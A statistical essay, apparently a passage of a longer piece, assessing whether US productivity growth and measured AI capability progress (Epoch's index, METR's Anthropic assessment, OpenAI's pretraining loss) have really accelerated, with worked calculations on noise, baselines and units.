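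This is good evidence that computers contributed, but growth accounting can't show what would have happened without them. Firms also buy more equipment in a boom, whatever its cause. Comparing countries helps with this problem. The OECD working paper found a significant break in the mid-1990s in the gap between American and European productivity growth, but none in the American series alone. It also found that European countries that used information technology more intensively had better underlying productivity growth. However, part of the change in the gap came from the end of Europe's long catch-up with the United States.

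### Why the boom ended

When the boom ended, U.S. business productivity growth fell from 3.2 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3 percent in 2004–2015, according to *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017), a report by Canada's Centre for the Study of Living Standards. On official estimates, slower growth in total factor productivity accounts for 60 to 65 percent of the fall, or about 1.2 percentage points, and slower growth in capital per hour for another 30 to 35 percent, or about 0.6 points.

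The financial crisis of 2008 came too late to have started the slowdown. DeLong (2014), in *Potential Output and Total Factor Productivity since 2000*, discusses Fernald's finding that growth in both labour productivity and TFP had slowed before the recession, and says he is reluctantly revising his beliefs about technological change because of it.

A simpler explanation is that computers brought large but finite gains. Once firms have reorganised their work around a new technology and built up a stock of equipment, productivity is higher but no longer rises as fast. Ten years of growth at 2.9 percent instead of 1.5 percent leaves output per hour about 15 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Growth then returned to about 1.6 percent, so the boom now looks much like a one-time rise in the level of productivity, spread over a decade. Growth accounting is consistent with this explanation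 but doesn't prove it, because most of the slowdown was in TFP, and growth accounting doesn't explain why TFP changes.

Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue instead that official figures have understated the gains from information technology since the 1990s, because they miss much of the value of software and other intangible capital. If so, some of the slowdown may be a measurement error. But undercounting by the same amount every year would lower measured growth in both the boom and the slowdown. The undercount can explain the slowdown only if it grew after 2005. The Cleveland Fed authors consider this possible but have not tested it.

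## American productivity since 2022 and the case for an AI effect

In February 2026 the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Financial Times* that AI's effect on American productivity had become visible. He estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the 1.4 percent average of the past decade. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) describes how he reached that figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had just cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while GDP seemed to be growing at an annual rate of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter. More output from almost the same number of workers implies higher productivity.

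The GDP figure was a running estimate that proved much too high. The first official figure was 1.4 percent, partly because of a government shutdown, according to Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* (2026), an article from The Economist. Brynjolfsson also has a commercial interest in the subject, as he co-founded Workhelix, which helps businesses adopt AI, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* (2026). He did warn that confirming a new trend would take several more periods of strong growth.

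### The official figures for 2025

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the first official productivity estimate for the year on 5 March 2026, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It lowered the estimate less than three weeks later, according to Reuters' *US fourth-quarter productivity growth revised sharply lower* (2026). All figures are in percent and cover businesses outside farming.

| Published | Annual average, 2024 to 2025 | Fourth quarter 2024 to fourth quarter 2025 | Fourth quarter alone, at an annual rate |
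|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March 2026 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 24 March 2026 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

The annual average compares all of 2025 with all of 2024, so it also depends on how fast productivity grew during 2024. If $G_1$ to $G_8$ are the annualised growth rates of the eight quarters of 2024 and 2025, then approximately

$$\text{annual average}\approx\frac{G_2+2G_3+3G_4+4G_5+3G_6+2G_7+G_8}{16},\qquad \text{fourth quarter to fourth quarter}\approx\frac{G_5+G_6+G_7+G_8}{4}$$

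Quarters in 2024 carry more than a third of the weight in the annual average, and the last quarter of 2025 carries only a sixteenth. Cutting that last quarter's growth by a full point therefore lowered the annual average by only about 0.1 points, while it lowered the fourth-quarter comparison by about 0.3. Brynjolfsson's 2.7 percent is close to the fourth-quarter comparison. The revised annual average is only 1.5 times his baseline of 1.4 percent.

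Productivity growth was also slower in 2025 than in 2024. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) gives the first official figure for 2024 as 2.7 percent, and CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows that the bureau had raised it to 3.0 percent by March 2026. One slower year means little in such a noisy series, but growth in 2025 does not look like a take-off.

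The latest figures are similar. Output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the quarter itself, as output grew 3.7 percent and hours almost didn't rise, according to The Tribune, and the bureau also raised its second-quarter productivity figure from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. This release includes the annual update of the national accounts, which the March estimates for 2025 did not (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026), so even the 2025 figures may keep changing. In van Norden's Canadian data, revisions to one-year productivity growth had a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points, slightly more than the gap between 2.1 and 1.4 percent.

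### Whether growth has doubled depends on the baseline

Longer periods reduce the noise, but economists choose different ones. The Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), by the Chicago economist Chad Syverson, compares growth since mid-2022 with the 2010s. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a Kansas City Fed bulletin, makes a similar comparison with industry data.

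| Comparison | Earlier growth (% a year) | Recent growth (% a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson | 1.4 (past decade) | 2.7 (2025) | 1.9 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, business cycles | 1.5 (2007–2019) | 2.2 (since the end of 2019) | 1.5 |
| Syverson | 1.5 (2010s) | 2.2 (since mid-2022) | 1.5 |
| Çakır Melek and Miller | 1.2 (2010–2019) | 2.5 (late 2022 to mid-2025) | 2.1 |

Only Çakır Melek and Miller's figures show a full doubling. That result depends as much on their lower baseline as on their higher recent rate. Against a baseline of 1.5 percent, growth of 2.5 percent would be an increase of two-thirds.

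Syverson's comparison covers about 16 quarters. If quarterly growth has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, as it did in 1996–2002, and quarters are independent, a 16-quarter average has a standard error of about 0.63 points. Average growth of 2.2 percent is then 1.1 standard errors above an unchanged trend of 1.5 percent and 1.3 below a doubled trend of 3 percent. Four years of data therefore can't rule out either trend, though one in between fits best. If the trend has risen by 0.7 points, it would take about 12 years of data to have a 50 percent chance of detecting the change, even if we knew the old trend and when the change began.

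American productivity grew faster than any of these rates in both the postwar decades and the computer boom. Haver Analytics calculates that growth averaged 2.4 percent over the eight quarters to the end of 2025, while the eight-quarter average never passed 2.0 percent in the decade before the pandemic. But that average exceeded 4 percent in 2010, during the recovery from the financial crisis.

The Economist article carried by Mint applies a similar check to Brynjolfsson's reasoning. GDP grew by 2.2 percent in 2025 and employment by 0.1 percent, a gap of 2.1 points. The gap has been at least 2 points in nearly a third of years since 1950, so the 2025 gap was ordinary by historical standards. The check is crude because it counts workers instead of hours, and the years with gaps that large include earlier booms. Trend productivity growth could still have risen from its low rate in the 2010s.

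### What the regime-switching models estimate

Models that switch between a fast and a slow growth rate are designed to detect such a return to an earlier rate. In January 2025, Kahn and Rich's model put the probability of the fast regime at 41 percent, according to the Cleveland Fed commentary. The model's growth rates are now 3.0 percent in the fast regime and 1.3 percent in the slow one, so that probability implies trend growth of about 2.0 percent.

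Most of the rise in that probability came from revised data. With the figures available in August 2024, the model still indicated slow growth, despite strong productivity in 2023. That September, statisticians revised the national accounts back to 2018. The revisions added 0.21 percentage points a year to productivity growth since late 2019, 0.28 points to growth in consumption per hour and 0.35 points to growth in real hourly pay. With the revisions and one new quarter of data, the model gave a much higher probability of fast growth from early 2023 onwards. Kahn and Rich think the changes to pay and consumption may have mattered more than the change to productivity.

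Pay has since become a weaker signal. The Tribune reports that real hourly pay rose only 1.0 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, less than half as fast as productivity. Workers' share of output fell to 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In Kahn and Rich's model, slow pay growth is evidence that a productivity gain is temporary. But if AI lets firms produce more with fewer workers, pay could lag behind a lasting gain, and the model would be slow to detect it.

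The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) applies a different regime-switching model to each productivity measure separately. With data to the end of 2025, it estimates a 57 percent probability of fast growth based on labour productivity and 21 percent based on total factor productivity (TFP), adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. The two measures moved together just after the pandemic, then diverged as investment in AI equipment surged. The paper concludes that workers have better tools, but that the economy has not yet become much more efficient overall.

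A similar gap opened in the 1990s. With hindsight, both measures show that fast growth had begun by the middle of that decade. To recreate the view at the time, the authors reran the model with data ending in 1997. Both probabilities were rising, the one based on labour productivity was higher, and neither was conclusive. The authors see the resemblance as grounds for "cautious optimism". They also note that the rerun used revised data, so the evidence available in 1997 was even less clear than their chart suggests.

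The resemblance is weak evidence, because the authors chose a year that they knew came early in a boom. To judge what the pattern is worth, we also need to know how often it appears when no boom follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{boom}\mid\text{pattern})}{P(\text{no boom}\mid\text{pattern})}=\frac{P(\text{boom})}{P(\text{no boom})}\times\frac{P(\text{pattern}\mid\text{boom})}{P(\text{pattern}\mid\text{no boom})}$$

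If mixed signals are equally common in both cases, the last ratio is 1 and the pattern is not evidence either way. The rerun provides one example of the pattern before a boom but doesn't cover any period when growth stayed slow. Running the San Francisco model with data ending in 1977, 1986 or 1992, when Kahn and Rich's model gave false alarms, would be a much better test.

### Did the pickup start before generative AI?

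Even if trend growth has risen, AI may not be the cause. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper published in November, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on total productivity growth appears small so far. They think the recent pickup comes mostly from factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, several months after the faster growth that Syverson measures began. He notes that AI investment was still small relative to the economy then. The pandemic-era increases in new business formation and job changes fit the timing better. He thinks AI could still have started contributing later, since AI investment was large enough by 2025 to be obvious in the national figures.

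One reply is that today's statistics reflect the machine learning of the 2010s, while generative AI is still too new to appear in them. In *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, McAfee (2026) attributes this suggestion to the economist Daniel Rock. It would fit the timing, but McAfee does not estimate how much the older systems added. McAfee and Rock co-founded Workhelix with Brynjolfsson.

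The cause also affects how long faster growth is likely to last. Conversable Economist, an economics blog, summarises a February 2025 speech by Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed. He discussed four explanations. Working from home, better matches between people and jobs, and a wave of new firms would each raise the level of productivity once. Only new technology could keep growth high as it spread from industry to industry. He found technology plausible because seven or eight of the ten industries with the largest productivity gains used technology or AI heavily. However, many of those industries, such as e-commerce and internet publishing, also benefited when the pandemic moved activity online. A technology can also bring a one-time gain, as computers seem to have done.

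### Investment, capacity use and the workforce

Firms' heavy spending on AI can raise measured productivity before anyone uses it much. Jason Furman of Harvard estimates that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, according to Mint. The estimate overstates their contribution because it does not deduct imported equipment such as chips. The Decoder objects that Brynjolfsson's figures may reflect this spending instead of any gain from using AI.

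The objection is incomplete, because building a data centre adds hours of work as well as output. It raises output per hour directly only if the work is more productive than average. Investment can also raise output per hour by giving workers more equipment. If capital's share of costs is one third, capital per hour would have to grow about 2 percentage points a year faster to explain the whole rise in productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent. A productivity gain from extra equipment would not appear in TFP growth, which fits the San Francisco Fed's results.

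Strong demand can also lead firms to work their staff and machines harder. The San Francisco Fed publishes a productivity measure that removes this effect, and it grew by only 0.2 percent over the year to the end of 2025, according to *Rast produktivnosti zaradi UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije* (2026), an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. On this evidence, hardly any of the growth in 2025 came from better technology or organisation. But these adjustments are estimates, and one year is short. Syverson writes that TFP, too, grew slowly in the 2010s and has grown faster since 2022.

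Changes in the workforce may explain part of the productivity growth in 2025. According to the article in Mint, tighter immigration policy removed many workers from farming, construction and other sectors with low productivity. Suppose 1 percent of all hours disappear, and those hours were half as productive as the average. Output falls by 0.5 percent and hours by 1 percent, so output per hour rises by about 0.5 percent although nobody has become more productive. This effect can't explain the strong growth of 2023 and 2024, because immigration was adding to the labour force then, which should have slowed productivity growth according to the Cleveland Fed analysis.

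### How much current use of AI could add

We can also estimate AI's effect from the amount of work people do with it. The article in Mint uses survey results from Alexander Bick of the St. Louis Fed and colleagues. The share of American workers using generative AI at work rose from 31 percent in late 2024 to 41 percent a year later, but most used it only occasionally. The share of all working hours that involved generative AI rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent in mid-2025. A review of studies in real workplaces found that AI raised productivity by 15 to 30 percent on average. Multiplying the two gives the contribution to growth:

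$$(5.7-4.1)\times 0.15\approx 0.24\qquad\qquad (5.7-4.1)\times 0.30\approx 0.48$$

AI would therefore have added between a quarter and half of a percentage point to productivity growth, a large part of the 0.7-point rise from 1.5 to 2.2 percent. According to the article, the estimate is too generous because it assumes that workers use all the time they save productively. Some workers may produce poor work that others have to check or correct.

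The estimate could also be too low. It is based on the hours people spend using AI, so it would miss most of the benefit when someone hands a long task to an AI agent, a program that carries out many steps on its own. Ma reports that Brynjolfsson has found a small group of "power users" who use agents to finish work in hours that used to take weeks. Agents have become more capable and more widely used since the mid-2025 survey, so the survey is a poor guide to the effect of agents in late 2026.

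Surveys of managers give mixed results. The Mint article cites a study by Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and others in which nine out of ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found that AI use was widespread but shallow. The executives reported larger productivity gains than were measured.

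### Are the gains in the industries that use AI?

If AI is driving the pickup, productivity growth should have risen most in the industries that use it most. Çakır Melek and Miller first asked how widely industries shared the gains. They ranked industries by their contribution to total productivity growth, from lowest to highest, and added up the contributions in that order. From late 2022 to mid-2025, the running total did not rise above zero until they included industries producing about 64 percent of the economy's output. The other 36 percent therefore accounted for all the net growth.

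Growth was more concentrated than in the 2010s. The largest contributors were retail, information, property and professional services, which had also led before the pandemic. Their contributions nearly doubled on average. Gains in a few industries could be an early stage in the spread of a new technology or reflect events in those industries unrelated to AI.

The paper then compares productivity growth with the share of firms in each industry that told the Census Bureau they used AI. In 2023–2025, an industry with adoption 10 percentage points higher had productivity growth about 2 points a year faster, and adoption accounted for 19 percent of the variation between industries. But this comparison does not subtract how fast each industry grew before, and software and data-processing firms might show rapid growth in any period. Adoption accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in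 how much each industry's contribution to total growth had changed since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although manufacturers used AI less.

Syverson made a similar comparison over longer periods. He multiplied each sector's productivity growth by its share of working hours, then subtracted the result for 2007–2019 from the result for 2019–2025. Sectors that used AI more had larger increases, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance.

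Retail was the main exception, with a large acceleration and little use of AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as large and much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson says that leaving it out means "treading on thin statistical ice". Removing the sector that fits worst will strengthen almost any correlation, much as choosing a break date after seeing the data makes a break look more significant. Retail is also awkward to ignore because much of the productivity revival of the 1990s came from retailers that used computers to manage deliveries and stock.

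The dates are a further problem, because Syverson's recent period begins in 2019 but his figures for AI use come from 2025. Sectors that were already growing quickly may have had more money to spend on AI, in which case growth led to adoption. Dates also matter in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, a working paper from the agency that compiles the American national accounts. Its main model links AI to higher productivity, but the results become less robust when the authors change their assumption about when AI became widespread.

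### The productivity J-curve

Weak productivity figures are not necessarily evidence against an AI effect. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that a general purpose technology, one with uses across most of the economy, first lowers measured productivity growth and later raises it, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve. To benefit from the technology, firms have to train staff, redesign jobs and reorganise their work. This is an investment, like putting up a building, but national accounts include the hours spent on it and mostly do not count the result as output.

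Suppose a firm's staff work 100 hours and produce 100 units. The firm moves 5 of those hours into reorganising around AI, and later each hour of ordinary work produces 6 percent more.

| Stage | Hours | Measured output | Uncounted investment | Measured output per hour | Output per hour including investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reorganising | 100 | 95 | 5 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
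| Afterwards | 100 | 106 | 0 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

Measured productivity falls by 5 percent, then rises by nearly 12 percent, although the true gain is 6 percent. TFP has an additional error in the later stage because the new way of working is a form of capital that statisticians do not count as an input. They attribute its contribution to output to greater efficiency instead.

In a whole economy, the error depends on how fast the uncounted investment grows relative to output. If that investment rises from 1 to 2 percent of output over two years, measured growth is too low by about 0.5 percentage points a year. The error disappears when the investment levels off as a share of output, and measured growth is too high when the share falls. Syverson says the underestimation could last well over a decade for earlier technologies.

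The J-curve makes it difficult to test AI's effect with productivity figures alone. Slow growth could mean that firms are still investing, and fast growth could mean that the investment is paying off. Brynjolfsson sees the 2025 figures as the start of a "harvest phase". Syverson, who developed the theory with him, thinks it is too early to know where the economy is on the curve. Ma reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, leaves open whether AI has a J-curve.

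Evidence about how firms work can help separate these possibilities. A harvest in 2025 would require many firms to have finished reorganising by then. The surveys that found shallow use make this unlikely, except perhaps among a small group of early adopters. Those surveys fit an investment phase better, in which case the pickup since 2022 needs another explanation. If firms are investing heavily in reorganisation, true productivity growth is higher than the official 2.1 percent. To find out how much higher, economists would need a separate measure of the time and money firms spend on reorganising.

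### A bet with terms fixed in advance

Years earlier, Brynjolfsson had bet Robert Gordon, the historian of productivity who had doubted the computer boom, that American productivity growth in private business outside farming would average more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. They registered the $400 bet on the website Long Bets. McAfee reports that Gordon pointed out that growth had averaged only 1.1 percent in the 2010s. Gordon told Marketplace that AI is "not going to be a revolution", though he expects it to raise productivity.

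Because the two economists fixed the series, the dates and the threshold in advance, neither can later choose a favourable starting point. But 1.8 percent is a low threshold for judging whether growth has changed. With quarterly noise of 2.5 points and an unchanged trend of 1.5 percent, a decade would average more than 1.8 percent about 22 percent of the time. The bet also doesn't test what caused any increase, because growth for any reason counts, including growth in the nearly three years before ChatGPT.

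Brynjolfsson is well ahead. Growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, and 27 of the decade's 40 quarters have passed. The remaining 13 need to average only

$$\frac{40\times 1.8-27\times 2.2}{13}\approx 0.97\text{ percent a year}$$

His chances depend on trend growth over the rest of the decade. The next table uses the same quarterly noise and assumes no further revisions.

| Trend growth from late 2026 to 2029 | Chance that Brynjolfsson wins |
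|---|---|
| 1.1 percent, Gordon's figure for the 2010s | 57% |
| 1.5 percent, the 2007–2019 average | 78% |
| 2.2 percent, the average since 2019 | 96% |

Brynjolfsson is therefore the favourite even if growth falls back to its old rate. Forecasters have been more cautious. On the forecasting site Metaculus, only 14 forecasters have answered the question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*, and they put his chance of winning at 66 percent. A recession or a large downward revision could still make him lose the bet, and the table doesn't account for either.

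## The measured pace of AI progress

Productivity figures reflect AI only through its effect on output. Several organisations measure the abilities of AI models directly, and some report that the pace of progress has doubled. The same two questions apply to these reports: whether the trend has shifted, and whether the new rate is unprecedented.

### Epoch AI's test for a change of slope

Developers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark can't show a long trend, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones solve nearly all of it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses a method from exam design in which the chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

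$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The same gain in ability that takes a model from 50 to 73 percent on one question would take a model at 95 percent only to 98, so the index counts the two gains as equal. Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) 150.

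Epoch scored 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a record. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break. The best fit put it at 8 April 2024, with progress rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a ratio of 1.85. The 90 percent interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

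A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch compared them with two criteria that penalise extra parameters. Both favoured the bend. By one criterion, the data are 5.7 times as probable with a bend as without, which is moderate evidence. Epoch's figures imply that the bend removed about 42 percent of the squared error, which corresponds to a break statistic of about 10. Andrews's thresholds for a change in average growth, with a search about as wide as Epoch's, are close to 9. But these thresholds are meant for large samples, and 17 points is a very small sample.

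Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later used a harder test. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each series and checked how well they predicted the rest. Progress had accelerated on the ECI, on an index of mathematics benchmarks and on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The best description was one line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. A fourth measure, built from the machine-learning tasks of WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it covers only about a year before reasoning models, so the test had little power to detect any.

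The faster rate has lasted. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates progress at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the earlier kind of model. The series shows a level shift as well as a growth shift, because the new line starts 4.7 points above the old one, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. This jump may be why the joined lines bent in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out.

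### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The pace of AI progress on Epoch's index has been roughly constant since late 2024. A second doubling, reported at one company, would have come later. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data and staff for 11 weeks. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

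METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. As hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, that version covers about 300 models and relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

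The estimate depends on which models METR includes. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the 1.7 figure, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the others.

| Models or method | Pace since October 2025 ÷ earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, before adding the latest internal ones | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's models, including the latest internal ones | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
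| All developers' models | 1.4 |
| Range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |

According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump in the spring of 2026, with no change in pace before or after it. The internal models make that argument harder to maintain.

Epoch's public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's models gained 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then 22.4 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The rate rose 1.7-fold, or 1.4-fold if the later period ends with Claude Opus 5 in July. With the June end date, the rate of improvement in the top score across all developers rose only 1.2-fold. Anthropic began the later period 3 points behind the leader and ended it in front, so part of its acceleration was catch-up, like Europe's after 1945.

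The cause of the speed-up is harder to check than the speed-up itself. METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number. METR writes that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other developers go faster.

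Noise also makes it hard to apply a fixed threshold. Anthropic has promised extra safeguards once AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August it said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An interval as wide as 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

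Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own capability index had risen at a steady rate. Both findings can be right, because one company can speed up while another doesn't. A mix of companies that sped up and companies that didn't would also fit METR's lower figure for all developers.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The largest reported acceleration is in a measure that uses no benchmarks. Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. They then test it on $N$ tokens it has not seen and calculate its loss:

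$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p_n$$

where $p_n$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company gives losses on its own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that solved open problems in mathematics. At 0.91 the correct token gets a probability of about 40 percent (as a geometric mean), and at 0.76 about 47 percent.

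METR calculated from OpenAI's data that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A rough calculation that treats this as no change gives a fall of 0.08 between March 2022 and December 2025, or 0.021 a year. Loss then fell by 0.15 in about a year, which is seven times as fast.

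But nearly all of the earlier fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released a year apart. Compared with that year, the recent pace is only about twice as fast. The sevenfold figure is large mainly because OpenAI made little progress in pretraining for almost three years. During that time it improved its models in other ways, such as reasoning, which doesn't lower this loss.

The slow stretch may also be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and thezvi mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the progress made before 2026 and exaggerate the acceleration afterwards.

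### Why a doubling can appear sooner here

The ratio of a change to its noise has no units, so we can use it to compare productivity with an AI index. In the next table, we divide the rise in the yearly rate by one year's noise, assuming we know the old trend and the date of the change.

| Series | Rise in rate | One year's noise | Ratio after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| American productivity in the mid-1990s | 1.4 | 1.25 | 1.1 |
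| Epoch's record scores, if deviations fade | 8 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| Epoch's record scores, if deviations persist | 8 | 4.4 | 1.8 |

The noise estimate for productivity assumes that quarters are independent, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points at an annual rate. For the index, the 13 reasoning models that set records typically lie 1.2 points from Epoch's line. If progress does return to such a line, one year at the new rate would put the best model 8 points above the old trend, which would be easy to detect. The last row is instead calculated as if every deviation were permanent, including measurement errors that the next model's score corrects, so it overstates the noise. Even so, a doubling can be detected sooner than in productivity data.

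Part of the reason is that the index tracks the best model so far, so a disappointing release doesn't lower it the way a recession lowers economic output. AI developers also release new models every few weeks, which provides data more often than quarterly economic accounts do.

### A weak baseline and few independent models

The recent trend has this low noise, but a claim of a doubling also depends on the old rate, which is much less certain. Epoch gives the original GPT-4 a central score of 126.2 points, with a 90 percent interval from 120.8 to 130.1. From the central score, progress to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 was 5.8 points a year, and the later rate of 14 is 2.4 times as fast. If GPT-4's true score was at the bottom of the interval, the old rate was 8.6 points a year, and the later rate is 1.6 times as fast.

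GPT-4 was also well ahead of earlier models, so a period that starts with it will look slow, much like one that starts at the top of a boom. Epoch's first test began in late 2021 and estimated the old rate at 8.3 instead of 6. METR has the same concern about its own baseline, since progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. On this evidence, a shift in the trend is likely, but we can't tell whether the new rate is unprecedented, because a consistent record of four or five years is too short to establish a historical range.

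The data points also provide less information than the same number of independent ones would. OpenAI made 10 of the 13 reasoning models behind Epoch's recent line, and some are variants of one another, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. One successful training method can therefore raise several of these scores at once.

Scores for the strongest models can be very uncertain too, because few tasks are hard enough for these models. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

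### How the units affect a doubling

A point on the ECI has no natural size. Epoch's choice of 130 and 150 to anchor the scale doesn't affect the near-doubling, because shifting the zero or stretching the whole scale evenly leaves the ratio of two slopes unchanged. But the near-doubling would vanish if each point above 127 represented half as much real progress as each point below it. The formula rules this out only if equal steps in the log-odds of a correct answer are treated as equal steps in ability, which is a convention. A percentage rise in the ECI is also meaningless, because the scale's zero is arbitrary.

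METR's time horizon has a real unit, but the apparent size of an acceleration still depends on the scale. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, against 7 months in the original estimate. On a logarithmic scale, progress is twice as fast. As a multiple, yearly growth rises from 3.3-fold to almost 11-fold. In hours, each year's gain would be larger than the last even if the doubling time had never changed. Epoch's test on time horizons, with a break in October 2024, found an acceleration of only 40 percent.

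Loss has a floor because nobody can predict text perfectly, and OpenAI doesn't know where that floor is. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove almost half of the reducible error if the floor were 0.6, and a sixth if it were zero. Measured as a proportion of reducible error, the rough sevenfold speed-up becomes eightfold with a floor of zero and about elevenfold with a floor of 0.6.

### Selected tasks and rising spending

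Epoch warns that the three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes it easy to train models on such tasks, and AI companies have deliberately done so. Progress may not have accelerated as much on work whose quality is harder to judge. WeirdML, where models get five attempts and no outside tools, provides some evidence for this.

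Revenue has also been growing faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. On a logarithmic scale, the 2026 rate is 1.8 times the 2024 rate, close to the speed-up in the models. Revenue pays for computing power and research, so some of that speed-up may last only as long as spending keeps growing this quickly.

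The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI, however, attributes its own acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and less to automation.

### From better models to economic growth

Higher scores don't automatically mean more output, even in software. In an experiment in early 2025, when Epoch's index was already rising at its new rate, AI tools made developers take 19 percent longer to finish tasks. METR (2026) says developers have probably become faster with AI since then, but calls its newer data very weak evidence of how much. People may also use the tools for tasks that weren't worth doing before, so METR (2026) asks about the value of work separately from its speed.

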